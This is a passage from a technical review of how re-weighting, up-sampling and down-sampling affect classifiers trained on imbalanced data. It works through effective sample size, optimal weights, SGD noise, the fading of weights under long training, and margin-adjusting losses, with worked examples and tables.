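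| 1,000,000 As, 100 Bs | 400 | 200 |
| 900 As, 200 Bs | 655 | 400 |

Another 100 Bs help far more than any number of extra As. Keeping all the As never helps more than doubling the down-sampled data would. Up-sampling has the same objective as re-weighting, so repeating each B does not raise the figure above 360.

Milder weights reduce the effective sample size less. Weighting for a 70/30 test mix gives an effective sample size of 692, and square-root weights give 800. Balancing the four combinations of class and background, the smallest of which has five photographs, gives 68 with re-weighting and 20 with down-sampling.

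In more general problems, the penalty for weighting can be unlimited. A weighted classifier converges only if the expected squared weight is finite, according to *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019). Otherwise, the sampling variance can diverge, according to *Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection* (2018). Class weights are always finite, so here the penalty is a fixed factor of 2.78, which matters less as the data grow.

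### The best weight in a linear regression

If full re-weighting removes bias and adds variance, the best weight should lie between the training mix and the test mix. *Optimizing Importance Weighting in the Presence of Sub-population Shifts* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2024) derives a large-sample approximation to this weight in a simple case. Two groups follow the same linear relationship between d features and an outcome, except that their intercepts, a₁ and a₀, differ. The noise has variance σ². The model's inputs do not include the group, so it must use one intercept for both.

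Let p_tr be the minority group's share of the training data, p_te its share of the test data, and p the share of the total weight that it gets in training. Average-loss training sets p = p_tr, and full re-weighting sets p = p_te. For n training examples, the expected squared error on the test data is approximately the sum of three terms:

- squared bias: [p_te (1 − p)² + (1 − p_te) p²] × (a₁ − a₀)²
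- variance: σ² × [p² / p_tr + (1 − p)² / (1 − p_tr)] × (d + 1) / n
- the noise σ², which no model can remove.

The bias is smallest at p = p_te and the variance at p = p_tr. At p = 0.5 and p_tr = 0.1, the bracket in the variance term is 2.78, the same factor that reduces 1,000 examples to 360. The sum is smallest at

p* = (p_te + η p_tr) / (1 + η), where η = σ² (d + 1) / [n (a₁ − a₀)² p_tr (1 − p_tr)].

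So p* is a weighted average of the test share and the training share, with more weight on the training share when η is larger. More features or more noise increase η, while more data or a wider gap between the groups reduces it.

Suppose the minority makes up 10% of the training data and half of the test data, there are 50 features, and the noise variance and the gap between the intercepts are both 1. With 500 examples, η = 51 / (500 × 0.09) = 1.13, so p* = (0.5 + 0.113) / 2.13 = 0.29. A minority example should then count 3.6 times as much as a majority example, rather than the nine times that would match the test data. With 5,000 examples, η falls to 0.113 and p* rises to 0.46. The table gives the error above the noise for each choice.

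| Training examples | Best p | Error with no weighting (p = 0.1) | Error at the best p | Error with full re-weighting (p = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.29 | 0.512 | 0.437 | 0.533 |
| 1,000 | 0.36 | 0.461 | 0.359 | 0.392 |
| 5,000 | 0.46 | 0.420 | 0.276 | 0.278 |

With 500 examples, full re-weighting is slightly worse than no re-weighting. The two are equal at η = 1, which is about 570 examples here. With 5,000 examples, tuning the weight is almost no better than full re-weighting. By the same formula, down-sampling 1,000 examples to 200 gives an error of about 0.505, which is worse than leaving the data unbalanced.

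If the two intercepts are equal, η is infinite and the best choice is not to re-weight. This fits a more general point in *A review of domain adaptation without target labels*. If the relationship between inputs and outcomes is the same in training and test, then with unlimited data, weighting helps only a mis-specified model, meaning one that cannot represent that relationship. The regression model here is mis-specified because it has one intercept where the data have two.

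*Partial Resampling of Imbalanced Data* (2022) reports that raising the share of rare examples improved classification, but that full balance was rarely the best choice, as the regression would suggest. However, larger datasets tended to have lower best ratios, whereas the formula for p* predicts that more data should move the best ratio closer to full balance. The study found no other dataset property, including the original imbalance ratio, that mattered much. The formula is a large-sample approximation for one kind of regression, so it is a poor guide to the best ratio for an arbitrary classifier and dataset.

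### Learning the weights from held-out data

In practice nobody knows the noise or the gap between groups, so Holstege and colleagues estimate the weights. They set aside part of the training data, fit the model on the rest with the current weights, and measure the loss on the held-out part, fully re-weighted to match the test mix. They then adjust the weights to lower the held-out loss, refit, and repeat. The procedure still requires the test mix and group labels, but it allows the best weights for training to differ from those used to measure the loss.

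They tested it on Waterbirds, CelebA (celebrity photographs classified by whether the hair is blond) and a two-class version of MultiNLI. For each dataset, they fine-tuned a pre-trained network and then retrained only its last layer, which is a logistic regression on the network's final features. They compared standard and learned weights for five methods, including re-weighting, down-sampling and group DRO, for a total of 15 comparisons. They measured test performance averaged equally across groups, or on the worst group for methods that aim to improve it.

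Learned weights gave a statistically significant improvement at the 10% level in 12 of the 15 comparisons, and at the 5% level in eight. Five gains exceeded one percentage point. With re-weighting on Waterbirds, average accuracy across groups rose from 90.9% to 92.0% and worst-group accuracy from 82.6% to 85.4%. With group DRO on the same data, worst-group accuracy rose from 84.3% to 88.5%.

The gains were least reliable on CelebA, which has over 160,000 training images. Learned weights for down-sampling left average accuracy unchanged and lowered worst-group accuracy from 87.6% to 83.3%. When Holstege and colleagues re-weighted only a fraction of CelebA, the benefit peaked at about 10% of the data and shrank at 5%, probably because the held-out set was then too small to choose weights reliably.

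These results rest on five runs per comparison and a one-sided test, but the experimenters tuned the remaining settings for the standard weights, which if anything favoured them. The accuracy figures support the claim that weights equal to the test share divided by the training share are not always best. They do not show whether the better weights were smaller, as the regression predicts, or larger.

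### Why the rare class can set the limit

If the Bs are the bottleneck, discarding As may do little harm. Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2023) prove a version of this in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*. "Nonparametric" means that they assume no particular form for the data, such as a bell curve or a straight boundary. The input is a single number between 0 and 1, and the two classes are equally common in the test data. They assume only that each class's density is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that its values at any two points differ by no more than the distance between the points.

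They study the excess risk, which is a classifier's error rate minus the lowest error rate possible. Under label shift, they prove that for any learning method there is some pair of class densities on which the expected excess risk is at least

1 / (600 × n_min^(1/3)),

where n_min is the number of examples in the rare class. The number of common examples does not appear. Even with infinitely many As, a learner knows the density of the As exactly but must still work out where the density of the Bs is higher, and only Bs carry that information.

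They then show that a simple method matches this rate. It down-samples to equal class sizes, divides the range into K bins, and predicts the more frequent class in each bin. Wide bins blur the densities by about 1/K, while narrow bins contain few examples, which adds noise of about √(K / n_min) to each estimated density. The two errors are equal when K is about n_min^(1/3), where each is about 1 / n_min^(1/3). Since no method can have a better worst-case rate, down-sampling is "minimax optimal" up to a constant factor.

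Having eight times as many Bs halves the bound, but going from 200 effective examples to 360 would change an error of this form by only 18%. The theorem ignores constant factors of any size, so it can't establish a difference that small. It shows that down-sampling is not much worse than the best method on the hardest problems, but it does not show that discarding the 800 As helps. Chatterji and colleagues also say that a method could do better if it exploited more structure than smoothness.

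Xia and Klusowski reach a similar conclusion about the bottleneck with a different analysis. Their upper bound for up-sampling is the sum of two terms, one that shrinks as the total number of examples grows and one that shrinks as the number of rare examples grows. Up to logarithmic factors, their guarantee for down-sampling has the same form, but its leading term is larger because down-sampling uses less data. In *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) obtain convergence rates for group DRO in which each group's rate depends on that group's sample size.

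The common examples can be useful under covariate shift, when the groups differ only in their inputs. In this second setting of Chatterji and colleagues, a majority example teaches the model something about any minority example with a similar input. The benefit depends on the overlap τ between the groups' input distributions, which is 0 if they share no inputs and 1 if they are identical. The lower bound becomes

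1 / (200 × [(2 − τ) n_min + τ n_maj]^(1/3)).

With 900 majority and 100 minority examples, the term in square brackets is 200 at τ = 0, 240 at τ = 0.05, and 600 at τ = 0.5. So when overlap is substantial, the guarantee for down-sampling is well short of the bound, and discarding data may be a real loss. Chatterji and colleagues think such high overlap is unlikely in real datasets.

They also ran a small experiment with cats and dogs from CIFAR10, a standard image collection. They started with 2,500 cats and 500 dogs, used 80% of the images for training, and trained convolutional networks with a re-weighted loss and early stopping. Adding only dogs raised accuracy on a balanced test set by about 6 points. Adding only cats helped little or not at all, and sometimes slightly lowered accuracy. Adding both in the original ratio was less than 2 points better than adding only dogs. This supports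 the claim that the number of rare examples limits accuracy. However, all of these networks trained on the full training data, so the experiment is not evidence for down-sampling.

### When discarding data improves the boundary

In *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) make the stronger claim that discarding data can lead to a strictly better classifier. They assume that a straight boundary separates the training classes perfectly, so average-loss training with the log loss converges to the maximum-margin classifier, the boundary with the widest gap to the nearest examples on either side.

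With one feature, and the As to the left of the Bs, that boundary lies midway between the rightmost A and the leftmost B. The rightmost of 900 As tends to be further from its class mean than the leftmost of 100 Bs. If both classes are Gaussian, these distances average 3.21 and 2.51 standard deviations, so the boundary sits about 0.35 standard deviations closer to the Bs than the midpoint between the class means. Down-sampling to 100 As makes the two distances equal on average and moves the boundary back to the middle.

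Suppose the class means are seven standard deviations apart, so that the training samples are nearly always separable. The shifted boundary misclassifies about 0.08% of new Bs, and a boundary at the midpoint misclassifies about 0.02%. The relative improvement is large, but both rates are tiny because the theory requires classes far enough apart that the training samples don't overlap.

The effect depends on the tails of the distributions. If each class is uniform over a fixed interval, 100 examples already reach close to the edge, so the other 800 As barely move the boundary and discarding them doesn't help. Chaudhuri and colleagues say discarding helps when the distributions have "heavy tails", but their theorems cover Gaussian and exponential-type tails, which are light by the usual definition, and exclude Pareto-type distributions, the standard example of heavy tails.

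When the classes are balanced but the groups within them are unequal, the direction of the boundary changes as well as its position. If the majority groups extend far enough beyond the minority groups, the minority examples never come close to the margin, and the classifier can then use the background as well as the bird. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that this happens when the majority's extremes exceed the minority's by more than the distance between the two background means. In that case, training on equal groups gives a lower worst-group error.

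To check whether this carries over to real data, they reduced the final features of networks trained on Waterbirds and CelebA to four dimensions. Retraining the last layer on groups balanced by down-sampling gave worst-group accuracies of 89% and 83%, compared with 66% and 40% for average-loss training on all the data. They also plotted the features and found that the groups did not look uniform, which is consistent with the theory but only weakly supports it. They compared down-sampling with average-loss training, so the results don't show whether a method that kept all the data and rebalanced it would have done as well.

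In the theorem for unequal classes, the two classes have the same shape and only the position of the boundary is wrong. Moving the threshold after training would fix that without discarding any data.

### Retraining a last layer when the classes overlap

Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, study the same problem for non-separable data and find that down-sampling does badly. They consider retraining the last layer of a network on n new examples with d features each, where d is smaller than n but not negligible relative to it. Both classes are Gaussian with the same spread, the loss is squared error, and the aim is to minimise the worst-class error, the higher of the two class error rates.

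Let π₊ be the rare class's share of the data, π₋ the common class's share, and δ = d/n. They prove that the weight on the rare class that makes the two error rates equal is

π₋/π₊ + (π₋/π₊ − 1) × δ / (2π₊ − δ).

This weight also minimises the worst-class error, provided that raising it always lowers the rare class's error and raises the common class's. The first term is the usual imbalance ratio, 9 on the 900/100 data, and the second corrects for limited data. The best weight is 9.4 with 10 features, 11.7 with 50 and 17 with 100. Once δ reaches 2π₊ (200 features here), no weight can equalise the errors.

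This is because the heavily weighted Bs are so few that the model can fit their noise. Their training losses are then lower than the losses on new Bs will be, so the boundary does not move far enough. Extra weight on the Bs moves it further.

Stromberg and colleagues treat down-sampling as the same problem with less data, which raises the ratio of features to examples from δ to δ / (2π₊), or from 0.1 to 0.5 with 100 features. *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization* (2021) derives the same factor for maximum-margin classifiers. The formula for the worst-class error depends on the sample only through d/360 for the best re-weighting and d/200 for down-sampling, where 360 and 200 are the effective sample sizes from earlier.

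Their equations give the following error rates for the 900/100 data with 100 features, when the class means are four standard deviations apart.

| Training | Error on As | Error on Bs | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 0.2% | 20.7% | 10.5% |
| Weight of 5 on Bs | 2.2% | 5.8% | 4.0% |
| Weight of 9 on Bs | 3.4% | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| Weight of 17 on Bs | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Down-sampling | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
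| No weighting, threshold moved to the midpoint | 3.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% |

Down-sampling has almost twice the error of the best weighting. The difference is small with 10 features (2.6% against 2.5%) and large with 190 (34% against 10%). But choosing 17 instead of 9 lowers the error on Bs by only about a tenth of a point and raises the error on As by 1.6 points.

The last row is better than any weighting. Unweighted training uses all 1,000 examples at full weight to find the direction of the boundary, and only the threshold is wrong. The last row corrects the threshold after training, as in the previous section, but in practice the right threshold has to be found, for example from held-out data. The correction works so well here because the classes have the same spread, so the As also provide information about the variation among the Bs.

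Stromberg and colleagues tested the weights, but not down-sampling, on images. They fine-tuned a network and retrained its last layer on as few as 20 examples for two tasks, detecting straight hair in CelebA (21% of images) and telling aeroplanes from trucks in CIFAR10 (9% aeroplanes). The formula needs the number of features that the network uses. They estimated this as the number of principal components that capture 99% of the variance, which was three for CelebA and two for CIFAR10.

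With 20 examples, the larger weights gave clearly lower worst-class error than the imbalance ratio. But because there are so few effective features, the correction soon becomes negligible as the number of examples grows. For 1,000 CelebA examples, it changes the weight only from 3.76 to 3.78, and neither was the best weight in the experiment. The correction is therefore mainly useful for very small retraining sets, where a sample may contain only one or two rare examples and the results are noisy.

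### The assumptions behind the disagreement

The conflict between Chaudhuri and colleagues and Stromberg and colleagues comes mostly from whether the model can fit the training data perfectly. If it can, the extreme examples determine the boundary and re-weighting loses its effect on the final model, so discarding As is one of the few ways to move the boundary during training. If the classes overlap, every A helps to determine the fit and weights still work, so discarding 800 As only adds noise. The first paper also compares down-sampling with unweighted training, while the second compares it with the best possible weighting. In the table above, down-sampling also beats unweighted training on worst-class error, 9.1% against 20.7%.

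Chatterji and colleagues differ from Stromberg and colleagues on how much a model can learn about the Bs from the As. If nothing connects the classes, even perfect knowledge of the As doesn't reduce uncertainty about the Bs. If the classes have the same spread, the As are very informative about the Bs. Real features probably lie between these cases, which a practitioner can easily test by training on all the Bs with different numbers of As.

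Intermediate amounts of rebalancing may be better than either extreme. In *Restoring balance*, Loffredo, Pastore and colleagues (2024) derive exact error curves for linear support vector machines on data with many features. They find that combining some down-sampling of the common class with up-sampling of the rare one improves performance, and that the effect depends on the imbalance, the data and the metric.

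The metric also explains why Holstege and colleagues recommend less than full weight while Stromberg and colleagues recommend more. The regression minimises average error over the test mix, and the extra variance from heavy weights increases that error. Under the worst-class criterion, heavier weights are worthwhile despite the variance because they reduce the error on the rare class. Among the weights listed in the table for the 900/100 data, 5 gives the lowest average error on an even test set, which is below the imbalance ratio of 9, and 17 gives the lowest worst-class error, which is above it.

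## Theory of training: why equivalent methods give different models

Re-weighting and up-sampling minimise the same objective, and both have an effective sample size of 360 on the 900/100 data. They can still produce different classifiers because training takes many small steps, each based on a few random examples, and the result depends on when it stops. Noise in the steps can make the two classifiers differ early in training, and very long training can cancel the effect of both methods.

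### Noise in the training steps

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic way to train a neural network, draws a small batch of examples, computes the gradient of their loss (how the loss changes with each parameter), and moves the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the move.

Suppose a model has one parameter and is trained on batches of one example, and the test data are split evenly between classes A and B. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients on the two classes. Up-sampling and re-weighting have the same expected loss, so they have the same expected gradient, 0.5 g_A + 0.5 g_B.

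The spread around that average differs between the two methods. If the classes have opposite gradients, g_A = −1 and g_B = 1, an up-sampled step uses a gradient of −1 or 1, while a re-weighted step uses −0.556 nine times in ten and 5 one time in ten. The variance of the gradient is 1 under up-sampling and 2.78 under re-weighting. *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* gives the general formula. A group with test share a, training share f and gradient g adds a × g² to the expected squared gradient under up-sampling, and (a²/f) × g² under re-weighting. The re-weighting term grows without limit as f shrinks toward zero.

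The effective sample size falls by the same factor of 2.78, and up-sampling does not prevent this. Up-sampling does reduce the gradient variance, which describes how much training fluctuates on a fixed training set. A larger batch also reduces it, and if every step used the whole training set, re-weighting and up-sampling would take identical steps.

### A problem with a right and a wrong minimum

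The paper uses a small example to show how this noise can lead training to the wrong answer. The population is 40% group 1 and 60% group 2, but the training sample is 90% group 1 and 10% group 2. The model has a single parameter θ. Group 1's loss is ½(θ + 1)² − ½ when θ is at most 0 and zero otherwise, so its minimum is at θ = −1. Group 2's loss is the mirror image, with its minimum at θ = 1 and a value of zero when θ is at most 0. The population loss is −0.2 at θ = −1 and −0.3 at θ = 1, so θ = 1 is the right answer. Re-weighting multiplies group 1's gradient by 0.4/0.9 = 0.444 and group 2's by 0.6/0.1 = 6.

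Near θ = 1, only group 2's examples have a gradient. Under re-weighting with learning rate η, drawing one of them multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − 6η, and the other 90% of draws change nothing. The paper calls a minimum stable if the expected squared distance to it does not grow. Each re-weighting step multiplies the expected squared distance by 0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − 6η)², so the minimum is stable only if η is at most 1/3. Under up-sampling, the factor is 0.4 + 0.6 × (1 − η)², and the minimum is stable for η up to 2.

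| | Largest stable learning rate at θ = 1 (right) | Largest stable learning rate at θ = −1 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Re-weighting | 1/3 | 4.5 |
| Up-sampling | 2 | 2 |

For any learning rate between 1/3 and 4.5, re-weighted SGD can settle only at the wrong minimum. The paper simulates η = 0.5, starting at θ = 1.1. At that rate, each group 2 example doubles θ's distance from the right minimum and moves θ to the other side of it, so θ goes from 1.1 to 0.8, 1.4, 0.2, 2.6 and then −2.2. These five draws from group 2 take about 50 steps. Once θ is negative, group 2's loss is flat, so only group 1's examples move θ, and they take it to −1. An up-sampled run that started at θ = 2 stayed near the right minimum.

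In this example, the largest safe learning rate under re-weighting is 2 divided by the weight. With the 900/100 data and an even test mix, the weight of 5 on each B would reduce this limit from 2 to 0.4. A class with 1% of the training data would need a weight of 50, which would reduce the limit to 0.04.

### What smaller steps change

At learning rates below 1/3, the right minimum is stable under both methods, so lowering the learning rate fixes the problem in this example but slows training. The noise in this example also vanishes at the minimum, because group 2's gradient is zero there.

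A second example in the paper uses V-shaped dips instead, with losses |θ + 1| − 1 and |θ − 1| − 1, and each group's loss is almost flat on the other group's side. The gradient has the same size however close θ is to the minimum. At η = 0.12, one re-weighted group 2 example moves θ by 0.72, most of the way from the right minimum to the border at zero. Near the wrong minimum, a group 1 example moves θ by only 0.053.

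The paper approximates the path of θ by a stochastic differential equation (drift plus continuous random noise) and works out how likely θ is to be at each minimum in the long run. With up-sampling, θ is about exp(1.67/η) times as likely to be at the right minimum as at the wrong one, or roughly a million times at η = 0.12. With re-weighting, the gradient variance is 182 times larger near the right minimum than near the wrong one, and θ almost always ends up at the wrong one. Reducing the learning rate strengthens this long-run preference.

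Reaching this long-run behavior can take a very long time, though. By the standard estimate for such processes, the time θ takes to escape from the right minimum grows like exp(0.37/η). The exponent is 3.1 at η = 0.12 and 37 at η = 0.01. A re-weighted run that starts near the right minimum with a small learning rate would therefore stay there for any realistic amount of training. But small steps can't move a run that starts on the wrong side to the right minimum.

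The advantage of up-sampling also depends on the two dips having the same shape. By the paper's formula for several parameters, if group 2's dip were equally deep but twice as steep, up-sampling would also favour the wrong minimum. The analysis explains how re-weighting can fail where up-sampling succeeds, but it doesn't establish how often such a choice between minima arises when training real networks.

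### Three experiments with up-sampling and re-weighting

The same paper compares the methods on real and simulated tasks. Two of the three experiments use Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of its gradients. This limits how far one heavily weighted example can move the model, so the large jumps in the θ example should not occur in the same form. But the noise remains, and up-sampling still did better than re-weighting.

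The task was to predict which of a bank's clients would subscribe to a term deposit; 4,640 did and 36,548 did not. The experimenters trained a three-layer network for five epochs (passes through the training data) and averaged the results of ten runs. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the model scores a random subscriber above a random non-subscriber. The AUC was 0.928 with average-loss training, 0.931 with re-weighting and 0.952 with up-sampling.

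For regression, they predicted house values in California, keeping only the 11,767 records below $200,000 and the 1,726 above $400,000. Mean squared error was 23% lower with up-sampling than with average-loss training, and 10% to 13% lower with re-weighting, which they tried with three sets of weights. Up-sampling results also varied least between runs. The test data were a random 30% of the records, which would have roughly the training mix, not the even mix that the weights assume. If so, the gain from up-sampling did not come from preparing the model for a different test mix, and its cause is unclear.

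The third experiment comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of actions. It estimates how valuable each state is under one policy (a rule for choosing actions) from data that another policy generated. The target policy moves left or right with equal probability around a ring of 32 simulated states, while the policy that generates the data favours one direction. If that policy chose its favoured direction 90% of the time, the weights would be 0.556 for that direction and 5 for the other, as in the 900/100 data. As the two policies differed more, the re-weighted estimates got worse, while the up-sampled estimates stayed close to the true values. This experiment used plain updates with a learning rate of 0.1, so its setup is the closest of the three to the theory.

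The paper doesn't describe tuning the learning rate separately for re-weighting. Its results therefore support up-sampling as the safer choice at a given setting, but they don't show that well-tuned re-weighting would perform worse. A study of multilingual language models, covered later, makes the same comparison at a larger scale.

### Why weights fade once the data are fitted

Many neural networks have enough parameters to fit every training example, so their average loss, re-weighted loss, CVaR and worst-group loss can all approach zero together. Which of the many near-zero-loss models training finds then depends on the path the optimiser takes, because the objective no longer determines it.

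A problem with two examples shows what happens to the weights. Suppose inputs are points on a line, the A nearest to the other class is at x = −1, and the nearest B is at x = 1. The model's score for B is wx + b, so it answers B whenever x is greater than −b/w. An example's margin m is the score in favour of its true class, and the log loss of a well-classified example is close to e^(−m). With a weight of 9 on the B, the total loss is about

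9 e^(−(w + b)) + e^(−(w − b)).

For any slope w, the best b is half the logarithm of 9, or 1.10, so the boundary is at −1.10/w. The weight has moved the boundary towards the A, as intended. But the loss keeps falling as w grows, so training keeps increasing w. The boundary is at −0.22 when w is 5, −0.11 when w is 10, and −0.01 when w is 100. It approaches 0, halfway between the two examples, where it would also be with equal weights.

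Because 9 e^(−m) ≈ e^(−(m − 2.2)), a weight of 9 has the same effect as subtracting about 2.2 from the margin m. This shift is large relative to margins around 2 but negligible relative to margins around 50.

The fading is slow because the slope grows roughly like the logarithm of the number of steps. Going from w = 5 to w = 10 takes about 150 times as much training.

With more than two examples, those far from the boundary have exponentially smaller losses, and eventually only the nearest ones affect the direction of the updates. The result is the maximum-margin classifier. Soudry and colleagues proved this for linear models on separable data, and Byrd and Lipton (2018) started from their proof in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* They point out that this classifier depends only on where the examples are, so neither repeating the Bs nor weighting them changes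 it. SMOTE doesn't change a straight boundary either, because its artificial Bs lie on lines between real ones and can't be nearer to the boundary than both. Discarding As can change the boundary, because it can remove the nearest A.

### Tests on images and text

Byrd and Lipton tested whether real networks, which are not linear, behave this way. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 CIFAR10 images of each, with class weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected the share of test images that the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, there was no clear relationship between the two.

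Networks trained with different weightings also mostly agreed on individual images. On average, 82% of the 17 weightings gave the same label to a test image, compared with 78% agreement between runs that differed only in their random starting point. The 82% comes from majority votes over nine runs, which remove some random variation, so the comparison slightly overstates how much the weighted networks agree.

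Other variants gave similar results. When Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels, so that the true classes overlapped, weights still had little effect because the network memorised the wrong labels. When they removed part of one class and lowered the weight of the intact class to compensate, the network still assigned too many images to the larger class. They suggest down-sampling as an alternative, since the class mix in the data did change the predictions, but they didn't directly compare a down-sampled network with a re-weighted one on the same imbalanced data.

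Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a pre-trained language model, to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. With the more extreme weights, the share of pairs it labelled as paraphrases took over 100 epochs to settle. Practitioners usually fine-tune BERT for only three or four epochs, and at that point the weights were still having an effect.

### How far the result extends

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, turned these observations into theorems. For linear models on separable data, they prove that the distance between the direction of the weighted solution and the maximum-margin direction is at most of the order of

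(log n + D + M) / (γ × log t),

where n is the number of examples, t the number of steps, γ the maximum margin, and M a bound on the weights. D measures how far the weights are from the importance that each example has in the maximum-margin solution. The weights appear only in the numerator, so they affect the speed of convergence but not where it leads. Training reaches the maximum-margin solution fastest when the largest weights are on the examples nearest the boundary, which are not necessarily examples of the rare class.

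If no straight boundary separates the data, the example weights keep their effect. Xu and colleagues split such data into a separable and an inseparable part, and show that the weights determine a unique, finite solution on the inseparable part however long training continues. Stromberg and colleagues studied this case when they retrained a last layer with fewer features than examples.

The result is weaker for neural networks. As the penalty on large parameters shrinks toward zero, the margin (after rescaling the parameters to a fixed size) converges to the same maximum for all bounded example weights. Two networks with the same margin can still classify new inputs differently, so the theorem does not prove that the example weights have no lasting effect on predictions. It also excludes networks with intercept terms, which most networks have.

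According to Stromberg and colleagues, *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan, Koh and Liang, 2020) found that loss weights affect larger models less than smaller ones. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan, Kolter and Ravikumar, 2022) covers methods that change the weights during training, including DRO. It showed that over-parameterised models trained this way end up close to the average-loss solution, even with a small amount of regularisation. Adapting the weights is therefore not enough for group DRO to avoid this result.

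### Why re-weighting still helps early in training

If re-weighting and average-loss training converge to the same solution, re-weighting can only help before training converges. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) explains this early benefit by the order in which a network learns to tell classes apart.

They trained a small convolutional network on four handwritten digits from MNIST, with 100 images of each of two digits and 10 of each of the other two. With the ordinary loss, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40 and the common digits from the rare ones by step 150, but it did not separate the two rare digits until step 183. With weights inversely proportional to class size, it learned all these distinctions at a similar pace, mostly by step 70. Test accuracy on the rare digits also rose much earlier.

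To explain the order, Zhao and Thrampoulidis replace the network with a model that has one freely adjustable vector per training example and one per class, and that fits the labels under squared loss. Training then splits into independent parts, each corresponding to a distinction between classes. The time to learn a part is inversely proportional to its singular value, which measures how much of the label data that distinction accounts for. Half the classes are common and half are rare, and R is the imbalance ratio. The learning times below are in arbitrary units and hold in the limit of very small starting values.

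| Distinction | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss, R = 10 | Square-root weights | Square-root weights, R = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between common classes | 1/√R | 0.32 | 1/√(R + 1) | 0.30 |
| Common against rare | 1/√((R + 1)/2) | 0.43 | √2/(√R + 1) | 0.34 |
| Between rare classes | 1 | 1 | 1/√(R + 1) | 0.30 |

Under the ordinary loss, the relative gap between the first and last distinctions is √R − 1, which is 2.2 at R = 10 and 9 at R = 100. With square-root weights, the gap never exceeds 0.41. Both versions end with exactly the same fit to the labels.

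The theory uses square-root weights, but the MNIST test used full inverse-frequency weights. Putting full weights into the same equations reverses the order, and the model separates the rare classes first and the common classes last, with the same relative gap of √R − 1. For one choice of digits, with 0 and 1 as the rare classes, the re-weighted network did classify those digits correctly from the start. Zhao and Thrampoulidis attribute the difference between digit choices to some digits being easier to tell apart.

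The mechanism needs at least two rare classes or two common ones. With only two classes, as in the 900/100 data, the model has a single distinction to learn, so the weights cannot change the order of learning. The analysis covers only how the model fits the training data, not its accuracy on new data.

### Stopping early or penalising large parameters

The two-example problem shows why early stopping preserves the effect of weights. The boundary is at −0.22 if training stops at w = 5 and at −0.11 if it stops at w = 10. It therefore depends as much on the stopping time as on the weight of 9, which the practitioner chose to match a test mix. Worst-group accuracy can also collapse late in fine-tuning, as the benchmark section describes.

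An L2 penalty, which adds a multiple λ of the squared parameters to the loss, has a similar effect because it stops w from growing without limit. In the two-example problem with a penalty on w alone, λ = 0.01 gives a w of about 4.3 and a boundary at −0.26, while λ = 0.0001 gives a w of about 8.2 and a boundary at −0.13. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty of 0.001 restored some of the effect of the weights on the cat and dog images. They regard this as a poor way to control the classifier, since a practitioner can't work out from the test mix how large the penalty should be.

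Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not restore the effect of the weights. This fits the explanation, because dropout does not penalise large parameters. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, is harder to explain. A residual network (a common image architecture) with batch normalisation still responded to the weights after 1,000 epochs, but the same network without it did not. Byrd and Lipton say the mechanism is unclear, because the final layer still grew large.

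*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025) is a small replication with mixed results for L2 penalties. On balanced cat and dog images, the effect of the weights disappeared by about epoch 230, and an L2 penalty partly restored it. On imbalanced images, with up to 16 times as many of one animal as the other, the weights did not correct the imbalance, with or without the penalty. The study used only three runs per setting and one penalty value, so the penalty may just have been too small.

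Xu and colleagues also warn that early stopping and strong regularisation don't necessarily improve accuracy on new data. Both methods preserve the effect of the weights, but they leave the model with a smaller margin, and a larger margin is one reason long training works well. A practitioner can check whether they help by measuring accuracy on held-out data during training, but the held-out data must have the same mix as the test data or be weighted to match it.

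### Losses that keep their effect in long training

The effect of the weights fades because the log loss has an exponential tail, so multiplying the loss by a weight acts like shifting the margin by a fixed amount. Two ways around this are to change the tail or to require a larger margin for the rare class.

*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto, 2021) takes the first route, using a loss that falls as a power of the margin. With a loss of 1/m in the two-example problem and a weight of 9 on the B, the best boundary gives the B three times the margin of the A, whatever the slope. For a loss of 1/m^α, the ratio of the margins is the ratio of the weights to the power 1/(α + 1). To give the B nine times the margin with α = 1, the weight must be 81. This fits the paper's finding that raising the usual weights to a power can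 improve the result.

The second route, margin adjustment, divides the margin inside the loss by a number δ set by the example's class, so a B with δ = 9 needs nine times the margin of an A with δ = 1 to reach the same loss. The table shows the boundary in the two-example problem, with e^(−m) in place of the log loss to keep the arithmetic simple. A more negative boundary leaves more room for Bs.

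| Loss | w = 10 | w = 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight of 9 on the B | −0.11 | −0.01 | 0 |
| Logit adjustment inside the loss | −0.22 | −0.02 | 0 |
| 1/m with a weight of 9 on the B | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Margin adjustment, δ of 9 and 1 | −0.60 | −0.78 | −0.80 |

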